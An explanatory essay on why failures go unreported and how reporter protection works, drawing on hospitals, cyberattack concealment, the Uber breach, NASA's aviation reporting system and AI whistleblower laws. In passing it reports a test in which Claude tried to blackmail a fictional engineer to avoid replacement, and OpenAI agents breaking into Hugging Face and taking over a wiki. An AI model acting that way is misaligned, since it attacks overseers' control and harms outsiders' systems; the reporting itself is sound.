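### "I did not think it counted"

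The obvious weakness of this view is that an engineer who was afraid to report a failure can give the excuse that it looked routine, and nobody can easily prove otherwise.

Some of the evidence suggests that misjudgment is only part of the explanation. In the survey by Evans and colleagues, 80.9 percent of doctors thought staff should always report it when a patient gets the wrong treatment, but only 54.1 percent of junior doctors and 39.5 percent of senior ones said they always did. So some doctors knew they should report the event but didn't always do so, perhaps because they were too busy or thought a report useless. Among the Los Angeles nurses, 17 of the 21 causes of the dispensing problem came up only in interviews and one only in written reports. Seferian and colleagues suspected that many nurses were more comfortable talking to outsiders than writing something their supervisors would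 read, which sounds more like fear than failure to notice.

A study could separate honest misjudgment from fear or shame by giving some teams a clear list of what to report, some a promise of immunity, some both and some neither, and then checking reports against logs. If people had honestly misjudged what counts, the list should raise the share of failures reported even without the promise. But frightened people might also report more with a list, because they could no longer claim not to know. So the study could also compare failures that staff caused with similar ones that they only witnessed. People who don't recognize a type of failure should miss both about equally, while people who are afraid or ashamed should mostly leave out their own.

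For a single case, messages sent on the day of the incident are better evidence than anyone's later account. An engineer who wrote to a friend that night that "this looks bad" can't credibly say afterwards that it looked routine.

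## The view that companies gain from silence

Even when staff notice a failure, recognize it as one and report it to their managers without fear, the public may hear nothing. More than a hundred people at Cruise knew that its car had dragged a woman, but the company left the dragging out of its written reports to the federal road-safety regulator, and shorter forms or kinder managers would not have prevented the omission.

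On this view, reporting breaks down mainly when a company decides whether to tell outsiders, because any harm from disclosure falls on the company while most of the benefit goes to other people. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, say that disclosure may expose an AI company to legal liability, closer attention from regulators and damage to its reputation, and may give its competitors an advantage. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, point out that a trick for getting around one language model's safeguards can often be reused on others. A company that publishes such a failure may therefore be protecting its rivals' customers, when it could protect its own by fixing the problem without telling anyone.

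### When silence is cheaper

A simple model shows how the decision looks to a company that cares only about its own costs. Let D be the cost of reporting a failure, H the cost of being found to have concealed it, and p the chance of discovery. Disclosure costs D for certain. Silence costs H only if somebody finds out, so its expected cost is p × H. Silence is cheaper when:

pH < D, or equivalently p < D ÷ H

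Suppose disclosing a failure costs a company $10 million (D), and being caught hiding it costs $11 million (H), which is the cost of disclosure plus $1 million for having hidden it. Silence then has the lower expected cost unless the chance of discovery is above about 91 percent, and few failures are that likely to come out.

| Situation | D | H | Silence is cheaper if the chance of discovery is below |
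|---|---|---|---|
| Small penalty for concealment | 10 | 11 | 91% |
| Large penalty for concealment | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Protection only for companies that report | 2 | 11 | 18% |
| Protection for every company | 2 | 3 | 67% |

A government can change the result by improving detection, which raises p, by increasing penalties, which raises H, or by protecting companies that report, which lowers D. The last row shows how protection can fail. If a new law caps what any company pays in lawsuits over AI failures at 2, whether or not it reported, a company caught hiding a failure pays only 2 plus 1 for concealment, so silence is still cheaper for most failures. The protection works much better if companies lose it by hiding the failure.

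The inequality doesn't include the benefit to other people. Even if disclosure would save other companies 500, the company that had the failure still compares 10 with 11p.

The model leaves a lot out. Companies rarely know p, which also rises with the number of people who know the secret. If each of 100 employees independently has a 1 percent chance of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent. H depends on what others can prove, and it is hard to prove that anyone concealed a failure nobody wrote down. A company that gains from silence therefore has a reason to discourage written reports or not to look very hard for failures, which can suppress reporting inside the company too. Some managers will disclose because they think it is right, whatever the consequences. D can also be negative if customers or regulators admire the company for its honesty.

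### Cyberattacks that companies kept from investors

This view is better tested in computer security than in AI, because researchers can sometimes establish both when a company learned of a breach and when the public did. In *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) compared attacks that American public companies disclosed with attacks they hid until someone else, such as a customer or the hackers, revealed them. Their sample had 276 attacks on 156 companies between 2010 and 2015. The companies disclosed 143 attacks before outsiders found out or at the same time, and described another 86 as immaterial, meaning too small to matter to investors. They withheld the other 47, meaning they had known about the attack for at least two days and said nothing when an outsider discovered it.

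In the following month, share prices fell by an average of 0.7 percent when a company disclosed a cyberattack itself and by 3.6 percent when an outsider exposed it. Amir and his coauthors concluded that companies hide the more severe attacks and disclose the milder ones.

The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for the possibility that investors were punishing the concealment itself. They also tried two measures of severity that don't depend on share prices. On an index from 0 to 10, based on things like the type and number of records stolen, withheld attacks averaged 4.92 and disclosed ones 4.32. The companies' own damage estimates averaged 1.81 percent of market value for withheld attacks and 0.62 percent for disclosed ones, but only 32 companies' estimates were available. Like the share prices, both measures suggest that withheld attacks were more severe, though neither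 difference is statistically significant by the usual standard.

A harder problem is that all 47 withheld attacks in the study eventually came out. Customers are more likely to notice a large theft than a small one, so the attacks that stayed secret may have been milder than the ones in the sample. For the same reason, nobody can use the study to count the attacks that companies successfully hid.

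The researchers also estimated how suspicious investors have to be before a company discloses. If investors think that a company may be hiding an attack, its share price falls a little even when nobody discovers one. The researchers assumed that losses from disclosed attacks were spread evenly between zero and the largest loss a company would admit to, which makes the largest loss twice the average, or 1.44 percent. The cost of silence is the probability that investors give to a hidden attack, multiplied by 3.56 percent, the more exact figure for the average fall after exposure. That cost reaches 1.44 percent when the probability is about 40 percent (1.44 ÷ 3.56). This probability measures what investors suspect, while p is the chance that somebody finds out, but the estimate is also consistent with companies disclosing once silence stops protecting them.

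Companies that disclosed also had more stock analysts following them, about 14 on average compared with 10 for those that withheld. Amir and his coauthors take this as a sign that companies are more open when outsiders are more likely to catch them. The gap may partly reflect company size, since big companies attract more analysts and can afford better lawyers.

When companies don't disclose an attack, they most often say it was immaterial. The researchers think the real reason is probably fear of lawsuits, which follow disclosure almost automatically. But in their data, the 86 attacks that companies called immaterial were milder than the disclosed ones by every measure, so the explanation was often true, even if it also saved the companies from being sued. AI companies can give the same explanation, and their securities filings rarely identify AI incidents, even those already in the news.

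A 0.7 percent fall in share price does not reflect the full cost of disclosure. Tosun's *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* found that the market reaction to companies' first publicly disclosed hacks was short-lived, but the effects on company policy lasted up to five years. Concealment can also lead to lawsuits. Shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent, accused it of fraudulently hiding a security glitch that had exposed users' private data, and the company failed to get the case thrown out, according to Reuters' *U.S. Supreme Court spurns Google bid to avoid shareholder lawsuit* (2022).

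### How Uber hid a breach for a year

In November 2016, hackers emailed Joe Sullivan, the security chief of the ride-hailing company Uber, that they had stolen its data and wanted money. His staff quickly confirmed the theft, which covered about 57 million users and 600,000 driver's license numbers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, was already investigating Uber over a similar breach in 2014 and had asked about any others. Sullivan had testified to the FTC about Uber's security ten days before the email.

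According to *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California), Sullivan, then Uber's security chief, told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out". The story outside the security group was to be that "this investigation does not exist." Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin through a program meant to reward researchers who report security flaws. In return, the hackers promised to delete the data they had taken and signed a secrecy agreement that falsely said they had taken none.

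Sullivan told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed, but he didn't tell Uber's general counsel. Dara Khosrowshahi replaced Kalanick in the fall of 2017, and Sullivan gave him a false account of the breach. When Khosrowshahi learned the truth, he fired Sullivan and made the breach public.

In October 2022, a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. A federal appeals court upheld the verdict (opinion reprinted in *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026). The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear his case on June 29, 2026 (*Order List*, 2026), so the conviction stands.

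Sullivan's lawyer, David Angeli, said after the verdict that his client's "sole focus" had been the safety of people's data. Getting the hackers to delete the stolen data may well have protected Uber's users, but Sullivan could have done that and also told the FTC. Prosecutors say that after the cover-up, the same hackers broke into another company, Lynda.com, and tried to ransom its data. An earlier report would have given the police a chance to stop them, though it might not have come in time.

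Uber had an interest in silence. When the FTC learned of the second breach, it withdrew its acceptance of a settlement with the company and prepared another with extra reporting duties. Sullivan also had a personal interest in silence, because news of the breach would have cast doubt on what he had just told the FTC. Khosrowshahi had much less reason to keep quiet. He had inherited the breach, so most of the blame would fall on his predecessors, but he would have shared responsibility for the concealment if he had continued it. A company's apparent interest in silence can therefore depend on who is in charge.

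In 2016, an executive in Sullivan's position had little reason to expect a criminal trial. Fortune (2022) reported that his was believed to be the first prosecution of a company executive over a data breach. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years' Probation*). RaDonda Vaught, the nurse who promptly reported her error, also received three years' probation. Their offenses were very different, and her patient died, but a nurse or an engineer who knew only the two sentences would have little reason to think that openness leads to a lighter punishment.

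### How a company's interest becomes an employee's

A company can keep quiet only if its employees do, and D, H and p differ for each of them. Managers may profit personally from a delay. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading at companies that withheld news of cyberattacks. Managers were less likely to trade on an attack before disclosing it if state law clearly required them to report it.

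Suppose a product manager's bonus depends on launching an AI system in June, and the system fails badly in a trial in May. If reporting the failure delays the launch, the manager loses the bonus. If the failure comes out two years later, the manager may have a different job, and the company will bear most of the consequences. The manager can therefore gain from silence even when the company would lose. A launch date also makes it easy to postpone a report without deciding to hide anything, because there will be more time to write it after the launch.

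Share awards give engineers a financial stake in the company's silence, even when they have no say in what it discloses. If most of an engineer's savings are in company shares, a scandal just before a share sale could leave them unable to buy a house. OpenAI's old exit agreements explicitly tied departing employees' equity to their silence. But there is very little direct evidence about how bonuses, launch dates or shares affect what people at AI companies report, so the argument rests mostly on what such incentives do elsewhere.

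Companies also control who may speak. They usually leave contact with regulators and reporters to a few lawyers, executives and public-relations staff. This is reasonable, because engineers with partial knowledge would give different accounts. But an engineer who isn't allowed to talk to a regulator can easily assume, as some at Cruise may have, that somebody else already has. At Uber, Sullivan was both security chief and deputy general counsel, so he ran the response to the breach and also helped prepare the company's statements to the FTC. Lawyers who direct an investigation can also limit who sees its findings.

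Some of this control extends to people outside the company. Bommasani and colleagues report that AI companies' terms of service often forbid safety research, so independent testers who publish a flaw risk a ban or legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for protection for such testing.

A company's interest in silence can't directly explain why it doesn't report failures its managers never heard of. In the latest federal study of American hospitals, the hospitals' own systems missed about half of the harmful events. Outside authorities required hospitals to report only a few of the events they did capture, and the hospitals failed to report most of those. If AI companies are similar, their internal systems miss many failures, so no one has to decide whether to tell a regulator about them. Managers still have some responsibility for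 the failures they never hear of, because they decide how much to spend on looking for them.

### The reasons companies give

Companies sometimes have good reasons to hold back. Early accounts of a failure are often wrong, and a company that blames the wrong component may lead its customers to fix something that works. In 2011, Sony briefly delayed disclosing a breach of 77 million PlayStation accounts, and said it had needed to fix the weakness first. This reason gets less convincing as the weeks pass. The retailer Target learned in 2013 that hackers had stolen data on about 40 million payment cards, and confirmed the theft only after outsiders had discovered it. The police sometimes ask a victim to stay silent while they investigate, but Amir and his coauthors found no such request for any of the withheld attacks in their sample.

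Security is a better reason for silence in AI than in many other industries, since a detailed description of how a model got around its safeguards could help others do the same. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that companies publish general information about a risk and give the details first to those who can fix the problem. OpenAI did this when it told the software maker JFrog about the flaw its own agents had used.

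Bommasani and colleagues also argue that most of what the public needs to know about AI models contains no personal information, though detailed records of use might. That exception matters for incident reports, because the best evidence of what a chatbot did wrong is often somebody's private conversation. On trade secrets, they think a company loses little by publishing what its competitors already know, and can give more sensitive information to the government in confidence. A company might reasonably doubt that a government can keep its secrets, and the researchers make their proposal conditional on good security.

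Companies also worry that reporting every odd output would alarm people needlessly. Gailmard and colleagues share this concern and recommend that mandatory reporting begin with a narrow set of severe events, because trivial reports can overwhelm regulators. But the company usually decides which events are trivial. The administrator of the German wiki would probably have disagreed with OpenAI's view that the takeover was nothing new.

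Nearly all of these reasons are about how much to disclose, when, and to whom. They can justify a delay or a confidential report, but they rarely justify telling nobody. One way to judge the sincerity of a company that kept the details from the public is therefore to check whether it told the victims and the regulator privately.

### Failures that companies disclose unprompted

AI companies do sometimes volunteer bad news. In May 2025, Anthropic published test results in which its new Claude model often tried to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. In November 2025, it announced that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few. OpenAI had also published examples of misalignment before the wiki story broke.

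The espionage case is the hardest to explain with the simple model. The victims might have noticed the break-ins, but they would have had trouble finding out which company's AI the hackers had used. Anthropic disclosed its part even though the chance of anyone discovering it was probably low.

Anthropic may have gained from this announcement, which advertised its ability to catch spies and supported its long-standing warnings about what AI can do. Some security specialists complained that the announcement contained too few technical details for others to use or check. A company that sells itself as careful also has more to lose from a cover-up than one that doesn't, which raises its H. The disclosure may still have been sincere, and other companies could learn from it either way.

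Disclosure can bring other benefits. If a failure is likely to come out anyway, a company that announces it first can explain it in its own words. A record of openness may help it recruit safety researchers or persuade legislators that strict rules are unnecessary. Bommasani and colleagues hope for a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety because everyone can see and check what the others do. Gailmard and colleagues suggest offering companies something in return for reporting, such as pooled data on failures across the industry.

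A race to the top needs most competitors to take part. A company that discloses ten failures looks worse than a rival that discloses none, just as the most open hospital units in Edmondson's study appeared to make the most drug errors. There was little sign of such a race in 2024, when an index cited by Bommasani and colleagues scored 14 major AI developers on how much they made public. The developers scored lowest on disclosing the effects of their models once people were using them, averaging 15 percent.

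It also matters which failures companies volunteer. Anthropic's blackmail result came from a fictional scenario, so there was no victim to sue or complain. OpenAI's published examples left out the wiki, which belonged to a stranger. Amir and his coauthors found a similar pattern with cyberattacks, where companies disclosed the milder cases and withheld the worse ones. Anthropic's espionage report is an exception, since the harm was real and the victims were outsiders, but the company could present the hackers as the culprits. A harder test of openness would be whether a company discloses a serious failure that hurt outsiders, was its own fault, and was unlikely to be discovered by anyone else.

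## Does protecting the reporter bring in more reports?

An American pilot who makes an honest mistake, such as flying at the wrong altitude, can report it to NASA within ten days and usually escape punishment. NASA has run this program, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, since 1976. It is the best-known attempt to bring in reports by removing the fear of punishment, and people who design reporting systems for hospitals and AI companies often model theirs on it. Pilots and air traffic controllers clearly use it a lot, but it is harder to show that the protection is the reason.

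### Why pilots would not report to their regulator

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and barely missed the mountain. NASA's *ASRS* recounts that the United crew told their airline, which warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to warn TWA's pilots.

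The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a national reporting program in April 1975. After six months it had received no reports, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). The FAA could fine pilots or suspend their licenses, and many pilots also thought it had misused information before. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes an earlier FAA study of near collisions that left participants convinced the agency had manipulated or omitted their data.

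The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency couldn't receive the reports itself. The FAA turned to NASA, which researched human error in aviation and had no power to punish anyone. NASA was soon receiving more than 5,000 reports a year, though the system's designers had expected 2,000.

The 1975 program failed even though the FAA had already offered to waive discipline, according to a circular from that year that Eisenbraun cites. This suggests that immunity wasn't enough and that pilots also needed to trust whoever received their reports. The comparison isn't clean, though, because NASA's version promised stronger immunity and had the backing of the pilots' and controllers' unions. The numbers are also somewhat uncertain, since Eisenbraun cites testimony that reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over, which doesn't fit with a starting point of zero.

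### What happens to a report

Take a pilot who drifts below the assigned altitude and thinks that a controller may have noticed. Under the procedure that Eisenbraun described in 1980:

1. The pilot fills in a form and sends it to NASA within ten days. The form has a detachable strip that identifies the sender.
2. A lawyer or pilot at NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA sends it, with the name still on it, to the Justice Department or the accident investigators, and copies the FAA.
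3. Otherwise an analyst reads it, and may phone the pilot for more detail. About 16 percent of reports needed a call.
4. NASA mails the strip back to the pilot as a receipt and blacks out anything else that could identify the sender, if possible within 72 hours. The report then goes into a database that leaves out the airline and the aircraft model, and NASA destroys the original after 45 days.
5. If the controller has told the FAA about the error, the FAA can still investigate and record a violation. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the license if the pilot can prove that the report went in on time.

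NASA keeps reporters' identities confidential from the FAA, so a report can't start a case against its author. Immunity matters only when the FAA hears about the same event from somebody else. The FAA justifies it by treating a report as a sign of a "constructive attitude", according to CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*.

The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or gross negligence, and a pilot with a recent violation on record can't use it. People who propose a similar waiver for AI can easily overlook the exclusion of accidents. An exact copy would protect an engineer who reported that an agent had been probing another company's server, but not one whose agent had already got in and done serious damage.

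The original waiver protected everyone involved in an incident if any one of them reported it within five days. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish it. He said it had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324, and that at least one airline was giving its pilots blank forms to protect themselves. The chairman of the congressional committee that oversaw the system replied that about 28 percent of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA didn't check with NASA within the 45 days it was allowed. The FAA settled for a compromise in which the waiver protects only people who file their own report.

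Reports to NASA rose after this partial loss of immunity, from a little over 5,000 a year to eventually about 32,000, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). The rise doesn't by itself show that the broader immunity was unnecessary, because, as Eisenbraun had pointed out, the new rule could increase the count on its own. Two pilots and a controller involved in the same incident used to need one report among them, but now each needed one, so the total could triple without NASA learning of any more incidents.

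### The immunity that ended in 1971

The FAA had tried immunity before. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) explains that many near collisions had gone unreported because people feared enforcement. From January 1968, the agency promised to take no action against anyone involved in a reported near collision, even if they had broken a rule. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) announced that the promise ended on December 31, 1971. The agency still asked for reports and said it would respond with corrections rather than discipline.

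If fear keeps people from reporting, reports should have dropped when the FAA revoked immunity in 1972. Eisenbraun writes that they fell dramatically, and that the FAA abandoned the system because it received too few to be useful. This is the most direct evidence that withdrawing protection reduces reporting, but it is weak because it rests on 1979 testimony to Congress from people who were fighting to keep NASA's waiver, and Eisenbraun gives no yearly totals. He also writes that the FAA revoked the immunity after about a year, but the agency's circulars show that it lasted four years.

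British politicians had the same argument with even less evidence. In May 1971, the member of parliament Norman Tebbit asked for a trial period in which nobody would face discipline over a reported near miss (Hansard, 1971). The minister refused, saying there was no evidence that discipline deterred pilots from reporting. Tebbit said controllers had told him it deterred them, and the trial would have been a good way to find out.

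The American totals for 1971 and 1972 might be unreliable even if somebody recovered them. In 1981 the government fired three quarters of its air traffic controllers for striking, and afterwards the FAA often cited a fall in near-collision reports as evidence that flying was still safe. *Aviation Safety* (Moore, 1987), a report for Congress, describes how a consumer group obtained the raw reports from three of the agency's nine regions and found that many had never reached the national database. The FAA then raised its count from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984, so the original count for 1984 had missed about half the reports. Pilots had already filed those reports, so no amount of protection for them would have fixed the problem.

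A more recent jump is just as hard to interpret. Controllers' reports and automated alerts of aircraft flying too close together rose from 1,895 to 4,394 in the year ending September 2012. The FAA thought the rise was probably because it had stopped punishing people who reported and had automated reporting at some sites. But AVweb's *Sharp Increase In Reported Near Misses* notes that government auditors were not fully convinced, because error rates had also gone up at sites with automated reporting.

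Aviation has the data to test whether protecting reporters brings in more reports. Radar records show how close two aircraft came whether or not anyone reports it, so an investigator could calculate the share of close encounters that were reported at one control center before and after a change in the rules. The half million reports that NASA had processed by 2001 aren't enough to calculate that share, and NASA warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of what happens.

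### Denmark's two laws

Denmark has a better before-and-after comparison. In 2001, it gave air traffic controllers immunity for incidents they reported promptly and made it an offense not to report. Peter Nørbjerg of Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, later wrote that the company received 980 reports in the year after the change, compared with about 15 in the year before. Most of the 980 were about kinds of events that controllers had not been reporting. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from about 15 to more than 40.

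The smaller figure is more convincing because it compares equivalent figures, and dangerous encounters are unlikely to have nearly tripled in a year, so controllers had almost certainly been withholding reports. But the law both protected people who reported and threatened those who didn't, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the protection.

Denmark's Act on Patient Safety, in force since January 2004, did something similar for hospitals. Staff have to report harmful events and near misses, and neither their employer nor the authorities may punish them for reporting. Hospitals filed nearly 6,000 reports in the first year. A decade later the national system was receiving well over 100,000 a year.

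That growth is much weaker evidence than the controllers' figures. There was no national system before 2004, so there is no baseline, and the law again combined protection with a duty to report. Denmark later extended the system to nursing homes, pharmacies and family doctors, and then to patients and their relatives, which would have raised the total even if hospital staff reported no more than before. The act also protects staff only from punishment for reporting an error, not for making it. A patient's complaint can still start a disciplinary case over the same event, so the act does little for a nurse who fears the patient's family.

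### Just culture in American hospitals

The most discouraging study, Marc Edwards's *An Assessment of the Impact of Just Culture on Quality and Safety in US Hospitals* (2018), found that just-culture policies, which punish only recklessness or intent, had little measurable effect. Edwards combined a survey of hospitals with published data on their performance and safety culture. Most of the hospitals had adopted just culture, and many respondents thought it had helped. Edwards suspected that one reason for the lack of measurable improvement was that peer review, in which doctors judge whether a colleague's care was good enough, had stayed punitive at many hospitals.

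This doesn't show that protection fails. Edwards compared hospitals at one point in time, did not measure capture rates, and relied on what hospitals said about themselves. A hospital could therefore report that it had adopted just culture after only holding a training day and putting up a poster.

Staff seem to value a promise of fairness less than a promise of immunity. A pilot who meets NASA's conditions knows roughly what will happen and has a receipt proving the report was filed. A nurse under a just-culture policy has to report first, then wait while a manager decides whether the error was honest or reckless, and that manager may be upset about what happened to the patient. But hospitals can't easily copy the pilots' arrangement, because NASA's waiver excludes accidents, and an error that seriously injures a patient is the hospital equivalent of an accident.

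### Blameless reviews in software companies

Software engineers have their own form of just culture, the *blameless review*. After an outage, the people involved write down what happened, why their actions made sense to them at the time, and what would prevent a repeat. The company agrees not to punish anyone for what they write. John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, advocated this practice in a widely read 2012 essay. He argued that engineers who expect punishment leave out the details that others need to understand the failure, which makes a repeat more likely.

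Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) recommends the same practice, with a written list of events that always require a review, such as any loss of data. It describes an engineer whose update took down an important service for four minutes. He reversed the update at once and wrote a thorough account. Colleagues gave him two bonuses, and he received applause at a company meeting that Google's founders attended.

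Stories like this probably reassure people, just as news of a prosecution frightens them. But companies tell these stories about their own good practices, and no published study appears to have measured whether blameless reviews increase the share of failures that engineers report.

Outages are also unusually easy to notice. When a website goes down, alarms go off and customers complain, so everyone already knows about the failure. A blameless review can make the explanation more honest without revealing any hidden failures. Many AI failures set off no alarm. If a medical chatbot gives a plausible but wrong dose, there may be no review unless somebody speaks up, and a review policy that applies only after an incident is declared doesn't help that person.

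Reviews can still reduce fear indirectly, because engineers see how the company treated the last person who made a mistake. An AI company could strengthen this effect by also reviewing near misses that employees volunteer, and promising in writing that these accounts will not affect their performance ratings. It could then compare its logs with the reports, as the hospital studies did with patient records, to see whether the promise increased reporting.

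### Whom the law protects in AI

No AI law seems to offer anything like NASA's waiver. Existing laws protect someone who accuses the company, but an engineer who admits a mistake could still face discipline for it.

California's general whistleblower law protects employees in every industry who report to the government, or to someone with authority over them, what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies two gaps that matter for AI. The general law doesn't protect contractors, whom AI companies often use for red-teaming, or employees who report a serious danger to the public that breaks no law.

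SB 53, the state's 2025 law on advanced AI, fills part of the second gap. It applies to developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train (Greenberg Traurig, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, 2025), so it leaves out most companies that only build products on top of such models. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The report must concern either a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

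San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* attributes this narrow coverage to late concessions and argues that many potential insiders are still exposed to retaliation. The Public Press reported that when it asked the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, about the changes, he indicated that he couldn't recall key details.

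The criticism is mostly right. A customer-support engineer who sees a chatbot encourage a suicidal user isn't a safety employee, and one death is far below the threshold. The law's defenders can point out that it requires a secure channel for concerns and makes companies post notice of employees' rights. Luskin (2025) credits it for both in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, although she is critical overall. The California Legislature also exempted whistleblowers' reports from the state's public-records law, so a journalist or competitor can't request them.

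The catastrophic threshold could discourage people from reporting even when it doesn't strictly apply to them. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the break-in at Hugging Face fell below the level at which SB 53 requires a company to report. Employees face a different test, but an OpenAI engineer worried about the June 27 alert, when nothing had yet happened to Hugging Face, would have had trouble arguing that it was a catastrophic danger.

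A bill in Congress would go much further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties, and members of the House introduced a companion bill. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and would cover reports of security flaws and substantial dangers to public safety along with violations of federal law. Workers could report to regulators, Congress or their own managers, and companies couldn't make them sign these rights away. The bill doesn't appear to have become law. If it doesn't pass by early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

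The European Union's whistleblower directive protects a wider group of people, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. They can report inside the organization or to a public authority, and they can go to the press if the authority fails to act or the danger is imminent. An employer that punishes someone for reporting has to prove that it had another reason. Under the AI Act's timetable, the directive has covered breaches of that act since August 2026. However, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) notes that the act's requirements for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Until then, staff who work with those systems have fewer breaches to report.

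| | Who is protected | For telling whom | About what |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Employees | Government, or someone with authority over them | Suspected violations of law |
| SB 53 | Employees who handle critical safety risks | Attorney general, federal authorities, internal investigators | Catastrophic danger, or a violation of SB 53 |
| Federal AI bill (not law) | Employees and contractors | Regulators, Congress, their managers | Security flaws, substantial public danger, violations of federal law |
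| EU directive | Workers, contractors, applicants, former staff | The organization, authorities, sometimes the public | Breaches of certain EU laws, including the AI Act |

An on-call operator who ignored an alarm could report under some of these laws, but none would protect the operator from punishment for ignoring it. The laws are too new for anyone to know whether they have changed how many failures people report.

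### Safe harbors for outside testers

A company can't fire independent red-teamers, but it can sue them or close their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed that developers make two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, the company would not sue people who test its models in good faith and follow ordinary rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would not suspend their accounts for the testing, or would at least give them an independent way to appeal. Testers need the second promise because checking whether a model will give dangerous advice usually means asking for it, which an automatic filter can't distinguish from misuse.

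Longpre returned to the subject with a larger group of 34 authors. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) summarize the group's view that many researchers don't report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer when the same flaw affects several. They propose a standard report form, legal wording that companies can adopt, payments for reporting flaws, and a coordination center that would send each report to every developer it concerns. The claim about unreported flaws is based on the experience of people in the field, and Longpre and Appel give no figure for how many go unreported.

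Unlike immunity, the center would solve the problem of reporting a flaw that several companies' models share. Without the center, a researcher who finds a trick that works on five companies' models would have to look up five sets of rules, and could be protected under one company's policy while violating another's. The first company to hear about the flaw also has little reason to tell its competitors.

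By 2024, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all had some form of safe harbor, mainly for traditional security research, such as finding a way to steal users' data. OpenAI extended its version to some research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the 2024 proposal, though Longpre and his colleagues thought its scope was still unclear. Anthropic and Meta kept the right to decide for themselves whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which makes the protection weak for anyone whose findings would embarrass the company.

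Several companies also pay people to report flaws, sometimes on terms that keep the findings private. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that defeated its biology safeguards, and required participants to sign a nondisclosure agreement. There is a good case for secrecy when a flaw could help somebody make a weapon, but these terms leave the company to decide whether anyone else learns of it.

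### SAFE, an AI exchange modeled on NASA's

The closest thing AI has to aviation's reporting system is still a draft. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited comments on a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, on August 4, 2026, two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The proposal came from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 100 organizations. Hugging Face, the chip company Nvidia and several others helped write it.

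Members would report when an AI system gets into somebody else's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it shouldn't. They would also report certain near misses. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, they would have four business days to file a confidential first report, 30 days to give a public account where appropriate, and 90 days to provide an update on the fix. A company couldn't excuse itself by saying it had thought the target was simulated. These rules would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, but it is less clear that they would have covered the German wiki, since anyone was allowed to edit it.

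Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that SAFE was modeled on NASA's reporting system. Both systems collect accounts of failures in confidence and look for patterns that a single organization would miss. But SAFE's reports would come mainly from organizations, while NASA's come from individuals. A pilot can write to NASA without asking the airline, but an engineer whose manager has concealed a failure would apparently have no similar way to report it to SAFE. SAFE would therefore do little about the fear that keeps people from telling their own company.

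SAFE would also be less independent than NASA's system. The alliance's members include companies that sell AI chips and security software, and they would have an interest in which failures the exchange emphasized and which products it recommended as fixes. NASA had nothing to sell, and the FAA paid for the system. The Linux Foundation does promise neutral governance that no one company controls, and government agencies could take part only as observers, which avoids the problem pilots had with the FAA.

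Aviation also has reporting programs closer to the industry, in which the company, the FAA and usually a union work together. FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* counts 767 of them at 262 operators. NASA says that programs closed to outsiders can collect details that a national system would never get, but that companies may be tempted to suppress whatever makes them look bad. A similar partnership with a regulator and a union might suit a large AI company better than a copy of NASA's system, though few AI engineers have a union that could take part.

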